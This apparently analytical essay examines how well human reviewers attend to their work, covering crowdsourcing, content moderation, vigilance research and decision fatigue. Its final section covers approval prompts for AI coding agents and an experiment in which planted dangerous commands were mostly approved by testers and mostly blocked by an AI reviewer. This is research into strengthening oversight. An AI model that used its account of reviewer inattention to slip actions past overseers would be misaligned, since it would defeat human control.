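Several things could explain the improvement. Some of the extra time went into counting pictures. The two experiments also asked for different kinds of text, so their rates of useless comments aren't strictly comparable. The average worker rated 2.2 articles, down from 3.6, which suggests the harder task may have driven away the worst offenders without making anyone else more careful. With only 14 articles, the higher correlation with experts could easily be due to chance.

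The new questions also lowered hourly pay. At 5 cents per rating, a worker who took the median time would earn $2.00 an hour in the first experiment and about $0.73 in the second. A worker who clicked through each rating in 30 seconds in the first experiment could earn $6.00 an hour, if nobody rejected the work.

Better pay may slow people down. CloudResearch's *A Simple Formula for Predicting the Time to Complete a Study* reports that Mechanical Turk workers take an average of 10.3 seconds per survey question, and that raising the pay rate and shortening the survey can increase that time by 36%. This figure doesn't separate the effect of pay from that of survey length.

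### Clicks, scrolling and pauses

Rzeszotarski and Kittur (2011), in *Instrumenting the Crowd*, tried to predict the quality of work from how people did it. Their software logged clicks, keypresses, scrolling, mouse movements and pauses. In their example, a diligent worker tagging an image types one tag, scrolls back to the image, pauses and types another, while a lazy worker types both tags without looking at the image again.

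The researchers tested this on three tasks. In the first, workers ticked the nouns in a list of 40 words and passed if they classified at least 80% of the words correctly. To encourage cheating, the researchers paid 5 cents, a fairly generous rate for such a short task. In the second, workers wrote tags for four images, and two raters decided which submissions were clear cheating. In the third, workers read a passage and answered nine questions.

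| Task | What the model predicted | Result | Always guessing the more common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding nouns | Pass or fail | 83.2% right | 62.7% right |
| Tagging images | Cheating or not | 93.0% right | 85.1% right |
| Reading comprehension | Number of correct answers | Correlation of 0.26 | Not applicable |

Only 17 of the 114 image submissions were clear cheating, which makes the 93.0% less impressive. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.61 for the noun task and 0.66 for the image task.

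The logs were least useful for reading comprehension, where most of the work is mental. The correlation there was 0.26, which accounts for only about 7% of the variation in scores. Reviewing an AI agent's plan is more like reading comprehension than like marking nouns.

The noun model also had an advantage because its inputs included the number of boxes a worker ticked, which is close to having the answers. Without the click data, its accuracy fell to 78.3%. The 185 noun submissions came from only 21 people, so the model was probably tested on workers whose other submissions were in its training data. Adding each worker's identity to a related model's inputs raised the correlation between its predictions and workers' actual scores from 0.33 to 0.89. Behavioral logs may therefore be more useful for identifying unreliable workers than for catching a reliable worker's occasional careless answer.

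The researchers also found that Mechanical Turk's own time records were inaccurate. On the noun task, which took 73 seconds on average, they were off by an average of 21 seconds. Workers often accept several tasks at once and leave some open while they finish others. The waiting times for GitHub code reviews had a similar flaw.

### How much time does a task need?

A supervisor can measure how long a task takes to do well by giving people different time limits and plotting the error rate against the time allowed. The error rate is typically high at very short limits, falls steeply around the point where the task becomes feasible, and then levels off.

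In one experiment, workers did ten common kinds of small task, each under seven different time limits and with no limit. They took 10.9 seconds to find a spelling error in a sentence when they had no limit, but with a limit of 5.5 seconds their error rate was only 10%. This is a problem for cutoffs based on typical times, because a rule that flags answers given in less than half the typical time would set the cutoff at about 5.5 seconds, when people who are trying can still get nine out of ten right.

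Some judgments need only a brief look. Seeing an image for 0.63 seconds was enough for workers to judge whether a label fitted it with an error rate of 10%, when they had unlimited time to answer.

The method can also work without known answers. In a follow-up, workers answered the same questions first with a time limit and then without one. When they had half a second to choose which of five actions an image showed, 82% of their answers differed from their later ones, about the rate random clicking would produce. With five seconds, 3% differed. Estimates from about ten workers cost about $5 per task and were usually within 20% of the value from a larger group.

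These curves describe the average worker, so an expert might need less time. They also come from people who were working against a countdown and presumably making an effort.

### Recovering labels from clicks that come too late

*Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing* (2016) presents a method for tasks such as finding the dogs in a large set of photos. The method shows workers items too fast for them to click accurately and corrects their errors afterward.

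1. A worker watches a stream of photos, each on screen for 100 milliseconds, and presses a key on seeing a dog.
2. The keypress comes an average of 378 milliseconds after the dog appears. By then, the worker is looking at the third photo after it.
3. A program treats the keypress as evidence about several recent photos. It gives the most weight to those that appeared about 378 milliseconds earlier.
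4. Other workers watch the same photos in different random orders.
5. The program combines the evidence from all the workers and labels the photos that keep appearing at the right moment before a keypress.

As a rough calculation, suppose reaction delays follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 90 milliseconds, and a worker presses the key exactly 378 milliseconds after a dog appears. If every photo was equally likely beforehand to cause the keypress, there is a 44% chance that the dog caused it. The chance is 24% for each of the photos just before and after the dog, and 4% for each photo two places away, so one keypress leaves a lot of doubt. But in a reshuffled stream of 100 photos, a photo that was next to the dog has only about a 2% chance of being next to it again. Combining keypresses from a few workers therefore makes the dog clearly more likely than any other photo.

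The method often produced labels about ten times as fast as conventional approaches. Its results show that hurried keypresses can contain useful information even when each one is unreliable, as long as the people making them are looking. Someone who pressed the key at random would only add noise.

This method would be hard to use for most oversight because every item needs several viewers, while an approval prompt usually gets one. It also fails when workers have to notice that something is missing, and many security flaws are omissions, such as a code change that leaves out a permission check.

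### Estimating error rates from disagreement

When several people label each item, a supervisor can learn who is reliable without knowing the right answers. Dawid and Skene proposed the standard method in 1979 to combine doctors' records about patients. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains that the method describes each worker with a confusion matrix, a table of how likely that worker is to give each answer for each true label. Its key assumption is that workers' answers are independent for a given true label.

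The simplest case has two labels, "safe" and "unsafe", and workers who are equally accurate on both. If worker $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, two workers agree when both are right or both are wrong. Their rate of agreement is

$$A_{ij} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j), \quad\text{so}\quad 2A_{ij}-1 = (2p_i-1)(2p_j-1).$$

Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 82% of items, and each of them agrees with Cara on 58%. The left side of the second equation is then 0.64 for Ana and Ben, and 0.16 for each pair that includes Cara. Solving for Ana gives

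$$2p_{\text{Ana}}-1 = \sqrt{\frac{0.64\times 0.16}{0.16}} = 0.8,$$

so Ana is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 90% for Ben and 60% for Cara. It assumes that the workers do better than chance, because accuracies of 10%, 10% and 40% would produce the same agreement.

The full method allows different error rates for different labels. It typically starts by treating the majority answer on each item as correct and counting how often each worker departs from it. It then gives more weight to the workers who seem more reliable, revises the answers, and repeats until the results stop changing much.

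A reliable worker's label can then outweigh the labels of two unreliable workers. If Ana labels an item "safe" and two people with Cara's accuracy label it "unsafe", the odds are $9/(1.5\times1.5)=4$ to 1 that it is safe, assuming both labels were equally likely at the start.

The method can also detect a labeler who always clicks "safe". That person's confusion matrix shows the same answer whatever the truth is, so the method gives their votes no weight.

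### When careless workers share a default

The method can fail badly if many careless workers give the same answers. Suppose three of five labelers click "safe" on everything, so the majority vote marks every item safe. If the method starts from those majority answers, it has no unsafe items to learn from, so it treats every "unsafe" label from the two careful workers as an error and never corrects this.

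A better starting point could fix that, but not if the careless workers share a shortcut that gives different answers on different items. Suppose they call an output safe whenever it looks polished, and polish has nothing to do with safety. They might agree with each other on 98% of items and with the careful workers on 50%. The agreement equations then give an estimated accuracy of 99% for the careless workers and 50%, or chance, for the careful ones, because the largest group's shortcut has been treated as the truth. Planted checks can reveal the mistake.

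Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove a more general result. When judges share errors, methods that assume independence can keep getting a fixed share of items wrong, however many judges vote, even if every judge is better than chance. In one of their examples, with three judges, such a method chooses the wrong label with near certainty even though it is given each judge's true accuracy. The paper is about AI judges, but the mathematics also applies to people who share habits.

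Differences in expertise can also make Dawid and Skene's method perform worse than simple majority voting. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) analyzes a case where this happens, with two types of item and workers who are each expert on only one type. An oversight team with some security specialists and some database specialists could have the same problem.

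Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) studied real careless workers in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, using two data sets in which earlier quality checks had identified spammers. The checks had flagged 19 of 123 people who rated harmful language and 40 of 207 Mechanical Turk workers who answered a survey. Most of the spammers answered much like everyone else. Those who did stand out tended to repeat one answer rather than click at random.

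The researchers also added artificial spammers who always gave the most common answer, and most of the three filters were poor at detecting them. On the Mechanical Turk survey, all three filters classified people less accurately than removing nobody would have. The filters also removed honest people with unusual opinions, so the researchers recommend removing fewer than 5% of labelers on subjective tasks. In a stream of approval requests, the most common answer is "approve", so these filters would have the most trouble detecting reviewers who approve everything.

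### Seconds per decision in content moderation

Moderators often have only seconds to decide. Tania Chatterjee interviewed moderators in India who reviewed posts from several other parts of the world (University of Queensland, 2025). They routinely had about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, which left 15 to 20 seconds for each. In Nairobi, workers for the outsourcing firm Sama had to act on each item within 50 seconds and earned about $1.50 an hour, according to accounts reported by Zeale.

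A daily quota lets moderators use time saved on easy items for hard ones, but a limit on each item does not. A moderator who reviews 1,500 items in an eight-hour day without breaks has an average of 19.2 seconds per item. If 80% of the items are obvious and take 10 seconds each, the moderator can spend 56 seconds on each of the others. A 50-second limit on each item would allow more time overall but leave less time for each hard case.

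Some moderators must also meet accuracy targets, which discourage rushing. The Hans India (2019) carried a Reuters report in which moderators at the outsourcing firm Genpact in Hyderabad said Facebook set targets for average review time. One moderator said they also had to reach 98% accuracy "on massive targets." Facebook disputed the report's analysis of pay, and Genpact said its wages were well above the industry standard. SiliconANGLE's *Facebook content moderators describe the total depravity of their jobs* (2019) reports the same 98% target at a site in Tampa, Florida, where many moderators apparently missed it.

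When audits are small, meeting such a target depends partly on chance. If an auditor checks 50 of a moderator's decisions each week, a 98% accuracy target allows one error. A moderator whose true accuracy is 98% would miss the target in about 26% of weeks, while one whose true accuracy is 95% would meet it in about 28%.

In content moderation, "accuracy" also means agreement with the auditor. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, disputes with quality-control reviewers take up moderators' time and attention and add to a rancorous atmosphere. A moderator facing an ambiguous post has reason to guess what the auditor would choose, even if they disagree.

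The workload can also grow even if the time per item stays the same. The Intercept (2020) reported that many outsourced Facebook moderators were to spend an extra 48 minutes a day viewing disturbing content. At 19.2 seconds per item, that would mean 150 more decisions a day.

When moderators have to meet a quota, a quick decision is weak evidence of carelessness, because careful moderators have to hurry too. Whether a moderator still slows down on difficult posts would be better evidence.

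### What do mistakes and reversals show?

Published error rates for moderation rarely separate careless mistakes from difficult judgments. ITPro's *Study calls for Facebook to stop outsourcing content moderation* describes an older estimate from the NYU Stern center. Users and AI systems flagged more than 3 million items a day, and Facebook reported an error rate of 10%, which implies about 300,000 mistakes a day. Some of those mistakes may have come from moderators who didn't look, and others from moderators who looked carefully but misread a joke in an unfamiliar dialect.

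The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report how many complaints they receive about moderation decisions and how often they reverse a decision as a result. The reversal rate depends on who complains, so it doesn't measure how often moderators are wrong. Suppose moderators remove 10,000 posts and are wrong about 5% of them. If half of the users whose posts were wrongly removed complain, along with 5% of the others, there will be 725 complaints, and a perfect appeals process would reverse 34% of the disputed decisions. If 10% of the others complain instead, the reversal rate falls to 21%, even though the moderators made the same decisions.

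Reversals are an even weaker measure of attention. A user may get a careful moderator's decision reversed by supplying context that wasn't in the post. A moderator who leaves every post up will have no removals for users to appeal. Software may also have made many of the reversed decisions.

A platform could use its own records to compare how often quick and slow decisions on similar posts are reversed on appeal. If the quick decisions were reversed no more often than the slow ones, there would be little reason to distrust them. The people hearing the appeals would need more time than the original moderators had, or they might repeat the same mistakes.

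*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI did half of Meta's content review by June 2026 and that the company planned to replace 90% of its review staff. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) describes a similar shift at TikTok. If AI takes over the easy posts, the remaining moderators will review a harder mix of posts, and an unchanged time target will be more difficult to meet.

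Meta employees have complained that the AI systems miss nuance, especially in languages other than English. In Harrison Dupré (2026), *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, the company replies that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans when acting against content that breaks its rules, and find 10% more violations. Meta's statement doesn't include either error rate. The comparison may also reflect the human moderators' working conditions, since people with more time per post might do better.

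### Labels that train AI

Moderators' hurried decisions can also affect future AI systems. Zeale reports that companies use the decisions made in Nairobi to help train software that detects similar content.

A 50-second limit would especially damage preference labels on long answers. At 200 to 300 milliseconds per word, reading two answers of 250 words each takes 100 to 150 seconds. A rater with 50 seconds could read half of the text at most, and would probably judge by the opening lines, the length or the formatting. Other raters under the same limit would probably use the same shortcuts and agree with each other as a result, and Dawid and Skene's method would treat that agreement as a sign of accuracy.

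Labelers who are short of time can also hand the work to a chatbot. Behavioral logs provide some clues, such as pasted text or frequent switching to another window, but honest workers do these things too. A rater who leaves the page may be checking a fact. In Rzeszotarski and Kittur's reading task, many of the successful submissions contained an answer that the worker had pasted from the passage.

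If many labelers use chatbots, the supervisor also loses much of the benefit of asking several people. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) shows how much the errors of different AI models overlap. If every pair of votes has an error correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ votes are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. By this formula, a correlation of 0.44 is enough to reduce nine votes to two.

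Dawid and Skene's method did little to correct for this. It was less accurate than a simple majority vote on two of the four tests (70.7% against 72.0%, and 77.6% against 77.7%), equally accurate on one, and slightly more accurate on the last (89.5% against 88.7%). All nine models were wrong on 51 items, so no weighting of their votes could have recovered the right answer on those.

A supervisor who hires nine labelers, each using a different chatbot, might therefore get the equivalent of about two independent opinions. If they all used the same chatbot, the number would be closer to one. Because their answers would match so often, the method could also rank these labelers above colleagues who did the work themselves.

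## Does judgment get worse over a long session?

A moderator who spends 20 seconds on each post in the morning may spend only 10 by mid-afternoon. Any of four changes could explain a quick approval late in the day:

- The moderator is tired and has become worse at telling harmful posts from harmless ones.
- Their attention lapses now and then, and they clear some posts without taking them in.
- Practice has made them faster at the same work.
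- They have seen so many harmless posts that they now want stronger evidence before removing one.

Tiredness alone doesn't explain the speed. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) summarizes earlier research in which fatigue made people react more slowly and get less done. The drift-diffusion model also predicts slower answers if tiredness lowers drift, so a tired reviewer speeds up only by settling for less evidence.

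### Two ways to miss more

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a reviewer can tell harmful items from harmless ones and how willing they are to reject items. In the theory, each item seems more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Harmful items seem more suspicious on average, but impressions vary, so some harmful items look innocent and some harmless ones look suspicious. The reviewer rejects every item that seems more suspicious than some threshold.

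Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the average impressions of harmful and harmless items, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, written $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A reviewer with a positive criterion is reluctant to reject. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, give the standard formulas:

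$$d' = z(\text{catch rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate}), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{catch rate}) + z(\text{false alarm rate})\right].$$

The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the reviewer rejects. The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 5% becomes −1.64.

Suppose a reviewer starts a session with a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. An hour later, the catch rate has dropped to 60%. The table shows three possible reasons.

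| | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the session | 80% | 5% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| More reluctant to reject | 60% | 1.3% | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Worse at telling items apart | 60% | 14.5% | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Approves a quarter of items without looking | 60% | 3.8% | 2.0 | 0.8 |

The three explanations give the same catch rate but different false alarm rates. The reviewer with lapses judges the items they look at as well as ever, but the lapses show up in the formulas as a mix of lower sensitivity and greater reluctance. Telling lapses from reluctance is hard in practice, because a supervisor would need a few hundred harmless items to distinguish a false alarm rate of 3.8% from one of 1.3%.

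If 2% of items are harmful, the more reluctant reviewer's overall accuracy rises from 94.7% to 97.9%, even though they miss twice as many harmful items.

Showing a reviewer their missed items again can also help identify lapses. *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) describes a task in which people look for a letter T among Ls and miss 5% to 10% of the targets, though all are clearly visible. In earlier work it cites, missing a target once usually did not change the chance of missing it again in the same display. A reviewer who catches most of their missed items on a second showing probably had lapses, while one who misses the same items again may lack the skill to recognize them.

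### Half an hour at the clock

During the Second World War, a Royal Air Force report found that radar operators became worse at detecting submarines after about 30 minutes and aircraft after about 45. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had air force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and Mackworth, who published the results in 1948, recommended limiting such shifts to 30 minutes. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare events the vigilance decrement.

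*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) recounts this history. Later laboratory work found that performance declined most when items arrived rapidly or when people had to compare each item with one they remembered. *Fatigue in radiology* notes that many of these experiments tested novices, typically for up to an hour.

There is much less evidence from real work. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in the medical database Medline, but found only four from real workplaces. One was the wartime radar report, which gave few details of its methods. Another found no decrement among 16 radar operators. In the third, airport screeners who worked for up to an hour, with breaks when they wanted them, caught as many fake threats as those who worked for 20 minutes, though performance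 declined over time when bags came quickly. The fourth was on breast screening in Norway.

Mackworth's observers had no control over the clock, so they couldn't go back to a jump they had missed. Someone watching an agent's actions scroll past in a live log is in much the same position. An approval prompt, however, stays on the screen until the user answers, so a brief lapse delays the answer but needn't cause a mistake.

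### When harmful items are rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this in a laboratory search task in 2005. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when they appear in no more than 10% of displays.

Experts show the effect too. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that they missed 12% of the cancers, compared with 30% missed in the clinic. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, because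 the radiologists may have searched harder in what was obviously a test.

The effect applies to each kind of target separately. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* found that people missed more of whichever target type was rarer even when the overall rate of targets stayed the same, which a general loss of vigilance can't explain.

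Part of the effect is what a reviewer should do, according to signal detection theory, to be right as often as possible. With a sensitivity of 2.5, the best threshold catches 89% of harmful items if half of all items are harmful. If only 2% are harmful, the best threshold catches just 37%, because a lower one would add more false alarms than catches. At that rate, keeping the catch rate at 80% makes sense only if a miss is about 18 times as bad as a false alarm. A company that scores its reviewers on overall accuracy therefore rewards them for using a threshold that misses most harmful items when such items are rare.

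Whether people adapt to rarity in this way seems to depend on feedback. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people search for a T among Ls when it was present in either 80% or 20% of displays. People who learned after each answer whether it was right missed more targets when they were rare, and gave up sooner on displays without one. People who got no feedback showed neither change and had more false alarms instead. Cox suggests they may have thought they were missing targets.

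Lyu and colleagues found a similar role for feedback in a medical task. They asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals whether pictures of white blood cells showed blast cells, which can be a sign of leukemia. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to report blast cells when the share of them fell from 50% to 20%, though the professionals shifted less. Neither group changed reliably without feedback. Sensitivity didn't fall in either group.

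A lack of feedback therefore doesn't reliably protect or harm reviewers. Lyu and colleagues note that people who already know a target is rare can show the effect without feedback, as radiologists do in the clinic. Users of coding agents know that nearly all prompts are harmless, and the feedback they get is lopsided because nothing visibly goes wrong after most approvals, including some harmful ones.

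A threshold learned when targets are rare can also persist after they become common. Novices who began with feedback were still reluctant to call cells blast cells in the next part of the experiment, where feedback stopped and half the cells were blast cells again. Reviewers who have seen months of harmless actions might likewise be slow to adjust when an agent starts misbehaving.

### A million mammograms

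In England, two specialists separately read each woman's mammograms, working through them in batches. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested whether readers' attention fades over a batch, in a randomized trial of 1,194,147 women at 46 screening centers. For half the batches, both readers worked in the same order, so any loss of attention would affect both of them on the same mammograms. For the rest, the second reader worked in the opposite order, so each reader was fresh for the mammograms the other read last.

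Cancer detection rates were almost identical when readers viewed cases in opposite orders (0.88%) and in the same order (0.87%). If attention faded, opposite orders should have found more cancers. In a further analysis, individual readers were about as likely to detect a cancer in the fortieth case as in the first, but the rate at which they recalled women for more tests fell from 6.4% in the first case to 4.6% in the fortieth.

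These batches may have been too short to show a decline in performance, since 40 cases take only 20 to 30 minutes. In a 2024 analysis of data from the same trial, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore followed readers through as many as 200 cases without a 20-minute break, which took most of them more than two hours. Average time per case fell from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds, and the recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24%. Both changes also appeared when readers saw the cases in reverse order, so easier cases at the end of a batch don't explain them. The researchers found no significant fall in cancer detection and concluded that accuracy improved with time on task.

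A small decline in cancer detection is still possible. In their model, every five additional cases multiplied the odds of detecting a cancer by 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 100 cases, the odds would fall by about 4%, with an interval from an 11% fall to a 2% rise. The Norwegian study of 610,104 women found that detected cancers fell by 5% and false alarms by 19% over the first 100 cases. The two countries' results are therefore more similar than they appear when labeled "no decrement" and "decrement".

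Both results fit readers who become more reluctant to recall women but are just as able to see cancer. As a rough check, the English screening program detected 81% of the cancers that came to light within three years. If a reader started at that rate and only their criterion for recalling women changed, the observed drop in false alarms over 200 cases would lower the catch rate to about 75%. That is a relative fall of 7%, close to the model's estimate of about 8% for 200 cases.

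Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest several reasons why mammogram readers hold up better than Mackworth's observers. The images don't disappear, the readers set their own pace and choose their own breaks, and they care about finding disease. They also read at least 5,000 cases a year. A developer answering approval prompts also controls the pace but probably lacks the training, and may see the prompts as interruptions to the real work.

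### Crowd workers over weeks and months

Hata and colleagues looked at much longer periods. They analyzed about nine million pieces of work from Mechanical Turk and compared people's accuracy when they started a type of task with their accuracy when they stopped doing it. They included only people who completed at least 100 tasks of the same type.

| Task | Median time worked | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
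|---|---|---|---|
| Describing parts of an image | 23.2 hours | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers about images | 14.6 hours | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking other people's questions and answers | 6.0 hours | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Workers also became faster with experience, and much of the extra speed seems to come from practice. The image descriptions showed a slight sign of reduced effort, as the share of two-word sequences that were unique fell from 82.4% to 78.4%.

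The checking task is the closest to oversight. Workers judged 50 question-answer pairs in about three minutes, or 3.6 seconds each. "Accuracy" meant agreement with the majority of three checkers, and the majority approved about 88% of the pairs that experienced writers produced. Someone who approved every pair would have scored about as well as the average checker, so workers could have caught fewer bad pairs over time while their scores stayed steady. The writing tasks are better evidence of lasting effort because they have no default answer that is usually right.

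People who became bored could also stop, and only 177 of the 3,913 checkers reached 100 tasks. The comparison spans each person's whole time on the task, so it could miss a decline within each sitting.

Differences in quality between workers were fairly stable. A worker's average quality on the first five tasks predicted their quality on the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4%. In a separate experiment with 1,134 workers, Hata and colleagues varied how accurate workers had to be for their work to count. A stricter standard didn't make workers more accurate, but those who fell below it tended to leave.

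### The dispute over decision fatigue

*Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) defines decision fatigue as a tendency to make less effortful decisions as the mental burden of earlier ones builds up. The best-known evidence is a 2011 study by Danziger and colleagues of Israeli parole hearings. The share of favorable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then recovered after a food break. The researchers suggested that tired judges were choosing the easy option, since refusing parole leaves things as they are.

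Weinshall-Margel and Shapard objected that the order of cases wasn't random. Prisoners without lawyers, who win parole less often, tended to come at the end of a session. Andreas Glöckner pointed out that favorable rulings took longer. A judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will fill the last few minutes with short ones, and most of those will be refusals. Either process could produce at least part of the decline even if judges decided cases the same way throughout a session.

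Similar patterns appear in medicine. *The effect of decision fatigue on surgeons' clinical decision making* (Persson, Barrafrem and colleagues, 2019) studied surgeons at an orthopedic clinic where appointment times were plausibly random. The share of patients they scheduled for an operation fell from about 40% to 20% over a half-day shift. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites studies in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics and opioids later in the day.

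These results differ in direction. Tired surgeons apparently did less, while tired doctors prescribed more. In research by the economist Handel, emergency physicians admitted 28% more patients to the hospital under their heaviest mental workload than under their lightest, when similar patients were compared. After seeing the data, a researcher can describe almost any of these choices as the easier one. This is less of a problem with financial forecasts because they turn out to be right or wrong. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* describes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts, in which analysts became less accurate when they issued many in a day.

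In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) studied nurses on a Swedish medical advice line who rated how urgently callers needed care. Two of the researchers had also worked on the study of surgeons. Before seeing the data, the team committed to the predictions that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings and would more often fall back on their own usual rating for each type of complaint.

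Shifts overlapped in the afternoon, which allowed a fair comparison because nurses on both shifts took calls from the same queue. Those on the morning shift had been working for 6.5 hours on average, and those on the afternoon shift for 0.6 hours. The odds of giving the usual rating were only 7% higher among the morning-shift nurses, with a 95% interval from 6% lower to 20% higher. Average urgency was nearly the same. Comparing calls before and after breaks gave no support for decision fatigue either. In all four main tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted effect.

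A simple comparison by time of day would have suggested the opposite. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m. and 19.3% at around 6 p.m., but Andersson and colleagues think this is mostly because different people call at different hours. A supervisor who sees more approvals in the evening should likewise check whether people run different commands then.

This is good evidence against a large shift toward the usual answer over a working day. It isn't evidence that the nurses' judgments stayed accurate, because the researchers didn't know which ratings were right. A tired nurse could mix up urgent and minor cases more often and still give the same average rating. Nurses also had to talk to each caller, typically for more than six minutes, which is harder to do without paying attention than clicking "approve".

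### Comparing early and late work

Reviewers are most likely to miss more as a session goes on when harmful items are rare, the work is monotonous and they can't control the pace. Decline is less likely among skilled people who set their own pace and can take breaks. But even they may become more reluctant to reject, and how much this matters depends on how readily they reject at the start. English mammogram readers began by recalling several women for every cancer they found, so they could recall fewer women and miss few additional cancers. A developer who already rejects hardly anything can't cut back in the same way without missing more harmful items.

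A supervisor can test whether judgment gets worse by planting harmful and harmless checks in random order throughout a session, then comparing results from the early and late parts.

| Response time | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Steady or higher | Steady or lower | Practice |
| Falls, mainly for approvals | Falls | Falls sharply | Shift toward "approve" |
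| Some very fast approvals | Falls | Falls by the same proportion | Lapses |
| Steady or longer | Falls | Rises | Tiredness |
| Falls | Close to the false alarm rate | Close to the catch rate | Disengagement |

In the last row, the answers no longer depend on the items. Real reviewers may show several of these changes at once. For example, someone can get faster through practice and also start to skip items. The supervisor can then learn little from their speed, and the catch rate matters most.

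A comparison of early and late judgments should follow the same people through sessions of similar length. Otherwise, if careless reviewers quit early, the late judgments will come mostly from careful ones and performance will seem to improve.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%, a supervisor also needs about 80 harmful checks from each part of the session. At the airport's planting rate, a developer who gets 50 prompts a day would take about 110 working days to supply them. A team of 20 could do it in just over a working week, but the pooled result wouldn't show which developers had stopped looking.

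## Do people read what AI agents ask them to approve?

An approval prompt gives a developer little to read. In Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, a typical prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite") and the command (`npm test`), then asks whether to proceed. In the example in Anthropic's documentation, the developer can approve the command, approve it and not be asked again about `npm test` commands, approve it and let an automated check review actions from now on, or say no.

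A plain "yes" runs one command. "Don't ask again" saves a rule that also covers future sessions in the same project, so a two-second click may approve hundreds of later commands that nobody sees. Answering "no" without a comment usually stops the agent's work. A developer who wants it to continue has to type a reason, so rejecting a command takes more effort than either kind of approval.

Claude Code's manual mode doesn't require approval for many commands that only read or list files. It does require approval for any command Claude Code can't fully analyze, including all commands longer than 10,000 characters. As a result, some of the commands people must approve or reject are the hardest to read.

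### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on whether people notice a dangerous request. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. That command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

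Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which an AI model reviews the agent's actions instead of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). The programmer Simon Willison points out that this still lets 11% through.

Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rejection rate stayed flat. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this kind of decline "approval fatigue", in which people answer so many prompts that they stop paying close attention.

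Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers rejected. The rest of the table follows from those figures.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers rejected 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked and 5.2% of those it allowed. The two rates should have been about the same if no testers had read the prompt, so some evidently did. The commands that got past auto mode were probably harder for people to recognize too. The lower rate is based on only six rejections, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large.

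### How much of this was inattention?

Some testers may have read the command and confidently approved it. Wiping a disk is disastrous on a developer's own laptop, but much less serious in a temporary environment that belongs to someone else. The post gives no response times, so we can't count the testers who answered too fast to have read the prompt.

It also doesn't report how often testers rejected harmless commands. If they rejected about 14% of those, the same as for dangerous commands, their answers didn't depend on whether a command was dangerous. If they rejected 3%, their ability to tell the two apart ($d'$) was about 0.8, which is poor but better than chance. If they rejected only 0.1%, it was about 2.0, which would mean they were fairly good at recognizing danger but extremely reluctant to reject anything.

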